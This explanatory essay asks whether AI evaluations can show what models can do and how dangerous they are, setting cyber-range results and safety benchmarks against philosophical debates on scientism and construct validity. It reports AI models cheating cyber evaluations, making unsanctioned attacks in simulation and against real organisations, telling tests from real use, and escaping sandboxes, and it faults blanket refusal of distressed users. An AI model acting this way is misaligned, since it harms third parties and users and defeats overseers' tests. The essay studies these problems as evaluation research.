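# Can empirical evaluation alone establish what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are?

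## What is an AI evaluation, and what is it asked to prove?

An AI evaluation is a procedure that runs an AI system on chosen inputs and scores what it does. The inputs may be exam questions, requests for help with a crime, or a simulated computer network that the system has to break into. Developers evaluate their models during training and before release, and government institutes, universities and specialist firms also run evaluations. Other people then rely on the scores. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists release criteria, marketing material, procurement guidelines and public policy among the things that test scores now inform.

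Most people who cite an evaluation score want to know what the system can do in general, how it will behave once the public has it, how much harm could follow, and whether its developer should release it. Evaluators and their critics disagree about how far a score can support conclusions on these questions.

### The main kinds of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so people can use it to compare systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a set of "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data, the flag. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which its developer Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks. No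 model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

Fixed tasks make such comparisons possible, but they become less useful for this as models improve. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes a related suite on which the newest models score close to perfect, even on the longest tasks. AISI caps how much text a model may process on each task, partly to keep the suite useful for comparing models, and acknowledges that the capped results understate what the models can do.

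Red-teaming is a search by people or programs for inputs that make a system fail or cause harm. Red-teamers have no fixed list of tasks and can adapt their attack to the system's responses. In February 2026, for instance, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. One successful jailbreak proves that the safeguards can be defeated, but a search that finds nothing is harder to interpret because the result depends on how long and how cleverly the red-teamers looked. Weidinger and colleagues judge that red-teaming exercises still fall well short of systematic assessment.

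Agent tasks put the system in a simulated environment and let it act over many steps, running a command, reading the result and trying again. Evaluators here test a model together with its harness, the software that supplies the model with tools, memory and instructions. AISI's "cyber ranges", simulated networks for practising attacks, are agent tasks. So is SandboxEscapeBench, which AISI released in March 2026 to measure whether agents can break out of the sealed-off software environments in which testers run them.

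Trials with human participants measure how people use a system or how it affects them. In a human uplift study, researchers compare people who attempt a task with the system's help to people who attempt it without. AISI has run large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, and a pilot study of how much models raise workers' productivity on common tasks. Trials like these were rare in the early years of generative AI. Weidinger and colleagues cite a December 2023 count in which fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations took account of interaction between people and AI.

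Their example of misinformation shows why the shortage matters. Researchers can check a model's factual accuracy from its answers alone. But they need human participants to learn whether anybody believes the false answers, and they have to study the wider systems through which people pass those answers on to learn how far they spread. A benchmark of factual accuracy doesn't measure belief or spread, however many questions it has.

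### Capability, propensity and risk

Capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it does so in a given test. Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has the choice. Evaluators can often measure either in the same simulated environment by changing how they set it up.

In a capability test, evaluators try to bring out the system's best performance through prompting, tools and extra training, a process called elicitation. AISI explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack the networks in its tests and gave it the access to do so, so a working attack counted as a success. In a propensity test, evaluators leave out the instruction and watch what the system does, so a working attack is a bad sign. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, reaching targets through software they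 depend on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Risk is how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, given who uses the system, for what, and against which defences. Those conditions lie outside the model, so the risk can change while every capability score stays the same. For example, a model poses a different risk when anyone can buy access than when only a dozen vetted security firms have it.

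### From a score to a verdict

AISI's best-known cyber range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, more than half of the attack.

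People can draw a series of claims from this result, each reaching further than the one above it:

1. Score: Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs.
2. Capability: it can take over a small, weakly defended network on its own, once it has access.
3. Behaviour in use: outside the test, it will carry out such attacks for people who ask, or without anyone asking.
4. Risk: its release would add some amount of damage to real organisations, with some probability.
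5. Acceptability: that risk is low enough, given the benefits, to justify release.

Each step down the list needs an assumption that the score does not contain.

Even the score depends on how the test was set up. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expects that a higher one would have produced better results. The sample of ten runs is also small. If the runs were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate stretches from about 7 to about 65 per cent. This uncertainty matters a good deal for judging how reliable the model is as an attacker, but much less for judging whether it can carry out the attack at all, since one genuine success shows that it can under the test's conditions.

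To infer a capability from this result, one has to assume that the simulated steps require the same skills as a real network of the same sort. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. One also has to assume that the model succeeded by attacking the network and not through a flaw in the test. Evaluators have reason to check this, because in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI concludes only that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable systems where somebody has already gained access to the network. With the transcripts checked, three complete runs are good evidence for a claim this narrow.

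Failures support much weaker conclusions than successes do. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which involves operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. But the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. In May, a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. Anyone who took the April failure as a limit on Mythos Preview would have been wrong within weeks.

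How a model behaves in use depends on its users, instructions and safeguards. AISI's testers told the model to attack, but most customers will never ask it to, and a member of the public who does may meet a version that refuses. The "3 of 10" result doesn't show how often a refusal holds, or what the model does when an attack would be a convenient way to finish some other job.

The simulation's omissions matter most for estimating risk. The range had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI therefore writes that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Even with better defences in the simulation, most of the risk estimate would still be unknown. A crude estimate of the added harm multiplies the number of attempted attacks by the increase in each attack's chance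 of success and by the damage a successful attack does. The range provides evidence on only part of the second factor: how often an attack succeeds with the model's help, on an undefended network, from a starting point inside it. Other evidence is needed to estimate how often the same attackers would succeed without the model, how many of them there are and what they would destroy.

Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* reports sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, but its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. (GPT-5.5 also scored 3 of 10 on "The Last Ones".) The argument gives some reason to doubt predictions of catastrophe based only on benchmarks. It is weak evidence against claims about capability, because a model may be able to do things that few people have yet tried to do with it, or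 that defenders have so far stopped. A few months without a catastrophe also don't rule out a rare and very damaging attack.

The last step, to acceptability, requires judging which harms people should accept and for whose benefit. AISI points out that the skills that help an attacker break into a network also help its owner find the vulnerabilities first. A decision about release therefore has to weigh the harm from attackers against the benefit to defenders. AISI doesn't make that decision in its post. It gives practical advice on security updates, access controls, configuration and logging, which is sound even if every step after the capability claim remains uncertain.

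### What rests on evaluation now

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them. By default, this class includes any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that providers must use standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and enforcement, including fines, is due from 2 August 2026. Because the Act lists model evaluation and risk assessment as separate obligations, a provider that has evaluated its model must still assess the systemic risks.

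A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how a provider can comply. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code's safety chapter requires providers always to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber use; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they write scenarios of how the harm could occur, run evaluations, estimate probability and severity, and compare the estimate with acceptance criteria set beforehand. They should release the model only if every risk meets its criteria.

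Under this procedure, providers choose for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, so the verdict depends on a decision that test results don't make for them. They must also judge risk against measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, so somebody has to decide in advance how much risk a given capability represents. Once that is decided, a test score can seem to settle the matter by itself.

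Developers' release policies have a similar structure. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. In the same year, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing before release "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests had not established that the models would give such help, so the companies were acting on remaining doubt. How much doubt should trigger safeguards is a matter of policy. Bengio and colleagues also say that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use.

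### Where the disagreement lies

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks evaluation is useless. Even Weidinger and colleagues, who strongly criticize current benchmarks, want a more mature science of evaluation, with theories about what it measures, instruments that give consistent results, and checks on whether those results hold outside the test. The dispute is over which claims evaluation results can establish alone on the way from a score to a verdict, and which also need theory, argument or a value judgement.

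To judge whether evaluation "alone" can establish a claim, it is more useful to ask which extra premises the claim needs, whether reasonable people dispute them, and whether more testing could supply them than to require that it need none. That requirement would make the answer trivially no, since even a thermometer reading shows a fever only to someone who trusts the thermometer. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to its ranges, so it can resolve some of its uncertainty about defended networks by testing, but it cannot determine that way how much risk a country should accept.

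Empirical evidence also includes more than evaluation results. Researchers can study the computations inside a model without scoring its behaviour on a test. They can also record how people use AI systems, or what goes wrong when they do. Medicine depends on such records. Weidinger and colleagues note that a US database of adverse events helped to reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17.

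AI now has incident records too, and one of them began inside an evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems on 28 July, during a routine cyber test with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. The agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had designed the exercise to measure capability, and it learned about the agents' conduct from its security team's monitoring and the investigation that followed. Someone can therefore doubt that evaluation is enough and still hold that evidence should decide the matter, as long as the evidence includes more than test scores.

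## When does trust in testing become scientism?

Scientism is a family of views that treat science as the only or highest authority on method, knowledge or what exists. Someone who thinks AI developers rely too much on test scores may accuse them of scientism. The accusation is fair only if the developers hold one of these views and that view is mistaken. Philosophers have classified and debated these views for decades, mostly in disputes about religion and the humanities.

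The word "scientism" makes the discussion harder because most people who use it mean it as a reproach. Tom Sorell, for instance, defines it as "putting too high a value on science", and Susan Haack defines it as an exaggerated kind of deference. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Scientism*, the word came into wide use in English only in the mid-twentieth century, probably under the influence of the economist Friedrich Hayek. In 1942 Hayek complained that social scientists were imitating the techniques and vocabulary of the natural sciences even where these did not fit the problem.

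In *What's so bad about Scientism?* (2017), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi objects to defining scientism in a way that condemns the view before anyone has examined it, much as defining abortion as murder would. An admirer of science could reply just as emptily by defining scientism as valuing science exactly as much as it deserves, and the two sides would then be arguing about a word. Mizrahi wants a definition that someone could accept as their own view and defend. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers explicitly defend scientism, but some do accept the label, including Alexander Rosenberg and James Ladyman.

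### Method, knowledge and existence

Mikael Stenmark's 1997 article *What is Scientism?*, in *Religious Studies*, supplied much of the neutral vocabulary for discussing scientism. Three of the forms of scientism he distinguishes bear on AI testing. Methodological scientism is the effort to get scholars in other fields to use the methods of the natural sciences. Epistemic scientism is the claim that all genuine knowledge comes through the natural sciences. Ontological scientism is the claim that only what science can discover exists.

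Rik Peels later drew a more detailed chart of the territory (Peels (2018), in *A conceptual map of scientism*). Mizrahi (2025), in *For and Against Scientism*, lists four versions of epistemic scientism from it:

- All genuine knowledge comes only through the natural sciences.
- The natural sciences provide the only reliable path to knowledge.
- The natural sciences can in principle answer every question.
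- The natural sciences can discover everything that anyone can know.

These versions are easy to confuse, but they fail in different circumstances. If a woman looks out of the window and sees rain, her knowledge is a counterexample to the claim that all knowledge comes through science, but not to the claim that science can discover everything knowable, since a meteorologist with a rain gauge could have found out the same thing. Peels also describes a partial version, in which the natural sciences are the only source of knowledge within a limited area that people don't usually assign to them. The claim that only tests give knowledge of AI systems is limited in the same way.

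Whether the methodological, epistemic and ontological forms of scientism are logically independent depends on their wording. Mizrahi defines strong methodological scientism as the claim that only scientific methods produce knowledge, which is almost the same as strong epistemic scientism. Stenmark describes the methodological form as a programme for how people should work, which someone can follow without believing that nothing else would produce knowledge.

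With that wording, a person can hold any one of the three and reject the others. Take a university dean who makes her historians use statistics because she finds statistical work easier to check. She may still believe that historians learned a great deal from archives without it, and that moral values exist although no science could discover them. Her scientism is purely methodological. An agnostic may think that science is our only route to knowledge but suspect that there are things nobody will ever know about, a god perhaps. If he is also happy for literary critics to carry on as they are, because he thinks criticism aims at something other than knowledge, he holds only the epistemic form. And a materialist may hold that nothing exists beyond the physical things that science can study, while being quite sure that she knows it is raining from looking out of the window, and seeing no reason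 for historians to imitate physicists. She holds only the ontological form. (She probably also has to accept the last of Peels's four versions, since on her view there is nothing for anyone to know about that science couldn't find.)

### The only source of knowledge, or the best one?

Most of the argument has been about epistemic scientism. *How Not to Criticise Scientism* (Hietanen, Turunen and colleagues, 2020) classifies it in two ways. Strong versions treat science as the only source of knowledge, and weak versions treat it as the best. Narrow versions count only the natural sciences as science, while broad versions include at least some of the social sciences and humanities, as the German word *Wissenschaft* does. The paper names philosophers or scientists as examples of each of the four resulting types.

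| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Alexander Rosenberg | B. F. Skinner, W. V. O. Quine, James Ladyman and Don Ross |
| **Weak** | Peter Atkins, Moti Mizrahi | Maarten Boudry |

Some of the placements are doubtful. Ladyman told the authors privately that none of the four types fits him, and Boudry does not call himself a proponent of scientism or find the term useful. Mizrahi counts psychology and sociology among the sciences in this debate, so his view seems less narrow than the table suggests.

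Narrow-strong scientism matters more for the argument, though it has almost no defenders. Hietanen and colleagues found only one clear supporter, Rosenberg, who writes that we should "embrace physics as the whole truth about reality". Critics still mostly target this type, and often attribute it to people who hold something milder. Hietanen and colleagues set aside popular science books because their writers may exaggerate to sell copies. That exclusion favors their finding, since a view with very few defenders in journals can still have a good deal of influence elsewhere. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea that only scientific claims deserve to be taken seriously is especially common in popular science writing, where authors often assume it without argument.

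### Does scientism refute itself?

The best-known objection applies scientism to itself. If it is rational to accept only what scientific research justifies, then it is rational to accept scientism only if scientific research justifies it. Critics such as Peels and Jeroen de Ridder argue that no research has done so, and that by its own standard nobody should believe it. Peels adds that no research could, because scientism can't be discovered by experiment or deduced in mathematics or logic.

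Hietanen and colleagues reply that weak scientism, which holds only that science is the *best* source of knowledge, leaves room for other sources, so its defenders can support it with ordinary good reasoning. Strong scientism, they argue, can be treated as a hypothesis. Researchers could compare scientific methods with their rivals on agreed criteria, such as how often each yields knowledge that lets people intervene successfully in the world. If scientific methods consistently did better and their rivals kept failing, that would be scientific evidence for scientism. They concede that without such evidence a person may adopt strong scientism only as a working hypothesis.

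Their boldest answer relies on what they call epistemic opportunism, the policy of using whatever practices can be shown to produce reliable knowledge and abandoning those that don't. If science consists in this policy, then it is by definition the only source of knowledge whose reliability we can check. But a definition this broad makes the conclusion nearly worthless, because it gives no reason to choose among experiments, archival research and philosophical argument until someone has established which of them works for the question at hand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly objects that a sufficiently broad reading of "science" makes scientism trivial.

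Hietanen and colleagues deny the charge of triviality because their criterion still excludes some sources, such as divine revelation or an intuition that nobody can check independently. It does exclude these, but only because it requires a check, and someone could require the same check without ever mentioning science.

The other general objection to scientism is a dilemma about the foundations of science. Scientists rely on their senses, memories and powers of reasoning, which nobody obtained from science. If a believer in scientism rejects these sources as unscientific, then science, which depends on them, is unjustified as well. If she accepts them, she admits sources of knowledge outside science, and it is no longer clear what scientism forbids. Critics often add that science also depends on metaphysical assumptions, such as the existence of an external world.

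Hietanen and colleagues reply that scientists can hope the world is orderly enough to study, without assuming that it is, and see whether they find any regularities. Scientists also check the senses and memory instead of taking them on trust. They repeatedly look for the errors these produce, correct them, and test whether the corrections improved their predictions. De Ridder had argued that such processing cannot raise the quality of poor material, quoting the programmers' rule "garbage in, garbage out". Hietanen and colleagues respond that water treatment plants turn sewage into drinking water. They admit that the comparison works only if the sewage contains some water, which means our ordinary faculties must be at least somewhat reliable to begin with.

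On this account, people must be able to find out how reliable a source is and under what conditions. A believer in broad scientism can therefore accept eyesight and memory, because scientists have learned to check them. But historians and sociologists also check their sources, so a believer in narrow-strong scientism needs a further reason to reject those sources. The authors conclude that the other three types survive both objections, though this doesn't show that any of them is true.

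### Weak scientism as a position somebody defends

Even if scientism survives the two general objections, it still faces counterexamples. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who knows that their toddler likes to be tickled. Strong scientism looks absurd here unless the parent learned this by doing science. The example also seems to be a problem for weak scientism, because it is hard to believe that a developmental psychologist would know this better than the parent.

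Mizrahi avoids the problem by limiting what he means by knowledge. His thesis is that "of all the knowledge we have, scientific knowledge is the best knowledge", and by knowledge he means the results of organised inquiry that each discipline publishes in journals and books. The toddler example therefore doesn't apply, because he is comparing physics and biology with philosophy and literary studies.

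Mizrahi argues that scientific disciplines surpass non-scientific ones in both the quantity and the quality of their output. They publish more and are cited more, and their results explain more, predict more accurately and let people do more things. He presents this as evidence, not proof, so he isn't refuted by the objection that success in science doesn't entail that science is superior everywhere. He also argues that if circularity ruled out supporting scientism with scientific evidence, it would also rule out proving the rules of logic, since any proof would have to use them.

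Hietanen and colleagues are unconvinced by the citation counts, and point out that the most cited people include Marx, Aristotle, Plato and Freud. Few people would infer that Freud's claims are among the most reliable ever published. The argument from quality is much better but more limited. It supports trust in science where science has already explained and predicted things successfully, and gives less support in a field where the scientific methods are new and people have had little time to check their predictions against what happened.

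### Putting every question about AI as a test

This section extends these categories to AI testing. The positions below are constructed for analysis and are not the stated views of any evaluator.

Methodological scientism about AI would be the policy of turning every question about an AI system into a test. The policy has considerable merit. A developer who claims that a model is honest, or safe for children, has said very little until somebody specifies what the model would have to do for the claim to be false. Writing a test forces people to specify this and lets others try to reproduce the result.

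Trust in testing goes wrong when evaluators can't build a test for a question and substitute a similar question that they can test. Weidinger and colleagues' example of misinformation illustrates this. Someone who offers a factual accuracy score as the answer to whether a model misleads the public has changed the question. Hayek had the same worry about social scientists who chose their problems to suit their favourite instruments.

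The philosopher John Dupré uses the phrase "scientific imperialism" for the tendency to apply a successful scientific idea far outside the area it was developed for, usually with less and less success. Benchmarks are good at ranking systems on a fixed task. Measuring wisdom or trustworthiness is a very different use, and an evaluator who uses a benchmark that way should provide some evidence that it still works. The weak form of methodological scientism avoids most of this problem. On Mizrahi's version, other disciplines would benefit from scientific methods but can produce knowledge without them. Applied to AI, this means that testing improves most inquiries into AI systems but isn't required for any of them.

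### Counting only test results as knowledge

A narrow-strong view about AI would be that only evaluation results give knowledge of AI systems. This is a partial form of scientism in Peels's sense. It isn't refuted by the self-reference objection that no benchmark has shown that only benchmarks give knowledge. The view is a claim about methods, not about any AI system, so it doesn't itself need support from evaluation results.

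The dilemma about foundations is a much stronger objection. Before anyone could learn something from Mythos Preview's score on "The Last Ones", people had to decide what would count as a full takeover of the simulated network, make sure the software had recorded the runs correctly, and have some assurance that the model had not cheated. Someone who sees in a transcript that the model cheated learns something about the model that the score would not show.

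Someone who believes that only scores give knowledge has no good reason to trust them unless she also counts such reading as a source of knowledge, and then scores are not the only source. She could reasonably call the reading part of the test, but by the same reasoning, interviews with users, expert judgement about the choice of tasks, and studies of the model's internal computations would also count as testing. The claim that only tests give knowledge would then mean just that people should look at AI systems carefully.

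Broad-strong scientism about AI is a more serious position. Someone who holds it would accept any kind of evidence about AI systems, but only if others can check how reliable it is. For example, two people can read the same transcript separately and compare their conclusions, and an investigator can check an incident report against network logs. This view excludes quite a lot, such as a developer's assurance that a model "feels" safe, but it gives evaluation no special authority over other evidence. There is a large, separate dispute about whether theoretical arguments about systems that do not yet exist can meet this condition.

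The narrow-weak view, that test results are the *best* source of knowledge about AI, is probably the most tempting. It is true for some questions and false for others. Ten recorded attempts at "The Last Ones" are better evidence of whether Mythos Preview can complete it without help than any expert's opinion. But the security team's monitoring was a better source than the test results on the agents' unsanctioned conduct during the AI Security Institute's test in July.

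Hietanen and colleagues recommend this sort of case-by-case comparison. They argue that whether somebody is guilty of objectionable scientism is an empirical question, settled by examining which methods work better for the goal at hand. On this approach, trust in testing becomes scientism when a person dismisses evidence because it isn't a test result, without asking how reliable that kind of evidence has been. It is sensible to trust a test over other evidence after comparing them and finding the test more reliable, or to dismiss a claim about AI because no method could show whether it is right.

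By this standard, few evaluators seem guilty of scientism. The AI Security Institute is open about what its simulations leave out, and Weidinger and colleagues want theory as well as better tests, so neither seems to think that scores are all there is to know.

An organisation can adopt a rule that makes sense only on a view none of its members would defend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a further sense of scientism that fits such cases, the belief that science gives conclusive guidance on how to act. Its example is a group of Cold War scientists who thought being rational meant applying algorithmic rules automatically. They hoped game theory, linear programming and similar tools would replace tacit judgement, and some of their work became United States policy on nuclear deterrence. A company would be treating its tests in much the same way if it released every model that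 scored below some threshold and never asked who set the threshold or why.

### Is a capability anything more than a score?

Ontological scientism about AI would be the view that a capability is nothing more than the scores. Ontological scientism in general, the view that only what science can discover exists, does not require this. Someone who holds the general view may still think that a capability is a physical fact about a model, which tests detect well or badly and which researchers might one day identify from the model's internal workings. Equating the capability with the scores also requires operationalism, the view that a concept means nothing beyond the procedure used to measure it.

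The physicist Percy Bridgman set out operationalism in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). Einstein had shown that physicists did not know what they meant by saying that two distant events happen at the same time until they specified how to establish it. Bridgman wanted to prevent another such surprise in physics, so he proposed that a concept is synonymous with the set of operations by which we apply it. The concept of length, for instance, is fixed once we have fixed the operations for measuring it. Psychologists had already met a cruder form of the idea in 1923, when Edwin Boring wrote in an article on intelligence tests that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant this as a narrow definition to start from, until further research allowed a wider one.

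People have argued for years about whether language models "reason" or "understand", often without agreeing on what would settle the matter. Operationalism is attractive here because it replaces the argument with a procedure. An operationalist chooses the tasks and the scoring rule, and defines "reasoning ability" as doing well on those tasks. Nobody can then accuse the evaluators of measuring the wrong thing, because they have defined the ability as whatever the test measures.

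The logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s held a related view, that an empirical statement is meaningful only if observation or experiment could in principle confirm it. Critics asked what observation could confirm that criterion itself. Unlike strict operationalism, however, the criterion allows different observations to confirm the same statement, so two tests can provide evidence about one capability.

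The standard objection is that if a concept means nothing beyond its measuring procedure, then two procedures give two concepts. Bridgman accepted this. We measure the length of a table with a rod and the distance to a star with light, and he held that these are strictly different concepts that ought to have different names. But people want to say that a good thermometer and a bad one both measure temperature and that the bad one gets it wrong. On the strict view, neither can be wrong, because each measures a different thing.

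The same thing happens with AI tests. The AI Security Institute admits that its limit on text makes the scores on one cyber suite understate what the models can do. If cyber capability is nothing but the score on that suite under that limit, the scores can't understate it. Raising the limit would define a second capability and leave the first unchanged. A new harness would define a third, and comparing two models under different harnesses would be like comparing one person's height with another's weight.

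An operationalist could reply that "the scores understate what the model can do" simply means that the model would score higher if the institute raised the limit. This turns a claim about a hidden ability into a prediction about another score, which anyone can test. The translation works well enough when somebody names the other procedure, but less well for capability in the usual sense, because nobody has a complete list of the conditions that might improve the model's performance. If an attacker finds a better way to prompt the same model next year, we would naturally say that the attacker discovered an ability the model already had, whereas the operationalist has to say that the attacker invented a new one.

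Operationalism also cannot explain why scores on different tests often rise together. The tests may draw on a shared ability. Or they may share a format, or their questions may have appeared in the same training data, in which case the correlation is weak evidence about ability. Evaluators can investigate which explanation is right for a given pair of tests only if they accept that a test can mismeasure a capability.

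## Does a test score measure a capability?

If a capability is more than a score, then anyone who reports a capability from a test score is making an inference that could be wrong. Some of these inferences are very safe. For example, a model that labels 90 per cent of a test's photographs correctly will probably do about as well on similar new photographs.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together suffice for a prediction like this. The model must be independent of the test questions, so developers can't have trained it on them. The questions must be a random sample of the kind the prediction is about, and there must be enough of them. If all three hold, the average over the sample approaches the average over the whole population as the sample grows, and a statistician can work out how far apart the two are likely to be. This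 doesn't require a theory of vision or of how the model works.

John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry largely because their models' scores in a contest showed that the models could predict the shapes of proteins. The contest, CASP (Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction), has run since 1994. Contestants receive a protein's chemical sequence and predict its three-dimensional shape. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so contestants can't look up the answers. Jumper and Hassabis's models did far better than any earlier method. The result is convincing because the contest tests exactly what biologists wanted the models to do, so nobody had to decide whether the models "understand" chemistry.

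### Rankings hold up better than scores

People usually want to infer more from a test score than how well a system did on that test. Between 2010 and 2015, computer-vision researchers competing on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web, cut the reported error rate from 28.2 to 3.57 per cent. Many took this as progress on image classification in general. That conclusion assumes that the results carry over to other collections of photographs, and that sorting photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories is a fair version of the general task.

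In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked whether the results carry over to a new test set, which they built by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models did 11 to 14 per cent worse on it, but their order stayed the same. Newer and more accurate models lost less than older ones, so Recht's team attributed the drop to small differences in how they had collected the photographs rather than to years of tuning to the old test.

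Salaudeen and Hardt later took six well-known learning algorithms that had raised scores on ImageNet and trained them on a different dataset, ImageNot, where they brought similar gains. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude from such studies that ImageNet scores are much stronger evidence of which model is better than of how good any model is. Hardt and Salaudeen argue that stable rankings are enough for tracking engineering progress.

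Rankings are less reliable when the models' scores are close. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that predicted how teenagers' lives had turned out, including their school grades. All predicted poorly. When the organisers resampled the test data, a different model came top for grades more than half the time. Even a stable ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough for a given job.

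Whether ImageNet is a fair test of image classification depends on what we mean by classifying images well. The dataset gives each photograph a single label, although about a fifth of the photographs have several plausible ones. To compensate, the contest allowed five guesses per photograph. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that, for a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks. A model that guesses two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, even if the photograph shows a dog in a street. Testing on more photographs wouldn't settle which model is better at classifying images.

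### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did. In the first half of the twentieth century, they mostly validated a test by comparing it with an agreed outcome. They considered an aptitude test for pilots good if it predicted who would pass flying school. But there is no such outcome for a test of anxiety or intelligence. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote their 1955 article *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* for these cases. A construct is the unobserved property that a test is meant to measure.

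Cronbach and Meehl proposed that researchers first say how a construct, such as anxiety, relates to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called this web of claims a nomological network. Researchers then derive predictions from it and check them. If anxiety rises before surgery and falls afterwards, scores on a good anxiety test should do the same. When a prediction fails, the test may not measure anxiety, the theory of anxiety may be wrong, or researchers may have run the experiment badly. One study therefore can't establish construct validity, and confidence in a test has to build up as different predictions succeed.

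If a benchmark measures reasoning, its scores should hardly change when someone swaps the names in a problem, and they should fall as the problems need more steps. They should also correlate more strongly with scores on other reasoning tests, even those in a different format, than with scores on memory tests. Evaluators can check these predictions by running models. But the predictions come from a theory of what reasoning is, and someone with a different theory would make different ones.

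Freiesleben and Zezulka think such theories are hard to find for language models. Nobody knows how closely a model's processing resembles human thought, so researchers who borrow psychologists' methods can't simply borrow their theories too. Without a good theory, it is also hard to notice the two standard faults of a test. The test may leave out part of the construct, as a reasoning test does if it contains only arithmetic, or its scores may depend on something irrelevant, such as whether the model has seen the answer format before.

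People also disagree about how to define the capabilities that tests are meant to measure. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) groups positions on whether AI systems "understand" by the standard they apply. Some require only that the system performs well, others that it has the right internal processes, and others that its words connect to perception and action. Two researchers with different standards could agree about every test score and still disagree about whether the model understands.

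### A safety score that rewards silence

Construct validity matters just as much for tests of what a model tends to do. Many safety tests count refusals, but Anthropic argued in a November 2026 research post that refusal rates alone give an incomplete picture of safety. Its example was conversations about suicide and self-harm. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as writing that when a user is in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure".

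A test that scores models by how often they refuse can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose it contains 100 messages: 30 ask for methods of self-harm, 50 come from distressed people who want support, and 20 come from people researching suicide prevention. One model refuses everything and scores 100 per cent. Another refuses only the 30 requests for methods, keeps talking to the people in distress, tells them where to find human help, and answers the researchers. It scores 30 per cent. Running the test on a million such messages would give us more confidence in the same wrong ranking.

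Anthropic recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. This separates the two models, since the first rejects 70 harmless messages and the second none. But the second model also offers help when it refuses the 30 requests for methods, and a third model that refused them without offering help would have the same two rates. The difference matters because many of the 30 people who wrote those messages may be in danger. To score it, somebody who knows about suicide has to judge the replies.

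Anthropic says that developers should have experts define an appropriate response. It also says they should test longer conversations, because people often extract harmful information gradually. In its own tests of Claude, it separates clearly concerning messages from harmless and ambiguous ones. In guidance on building evaluations, it also suggests splitting a construct into several parts and scoring each as a pass or a fail.

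The problem is probably widespread. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (January 2026) reports that 79 per cent of safety benchmarks reduce safety to a pass rate without accounting for how severe the failures are. It also warns that halving a model's toxicity score may not halve the harm.

In the November post, which Ryan quotes, Anthropic says that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". An operationalist could accept this as a complete definition of "safer". But Anthropic adds that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, which makes sense only if an evaluation can be wrong about safety. Anthropic had already written in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) that many evaluation suites are limited as indicators of capability or safety.

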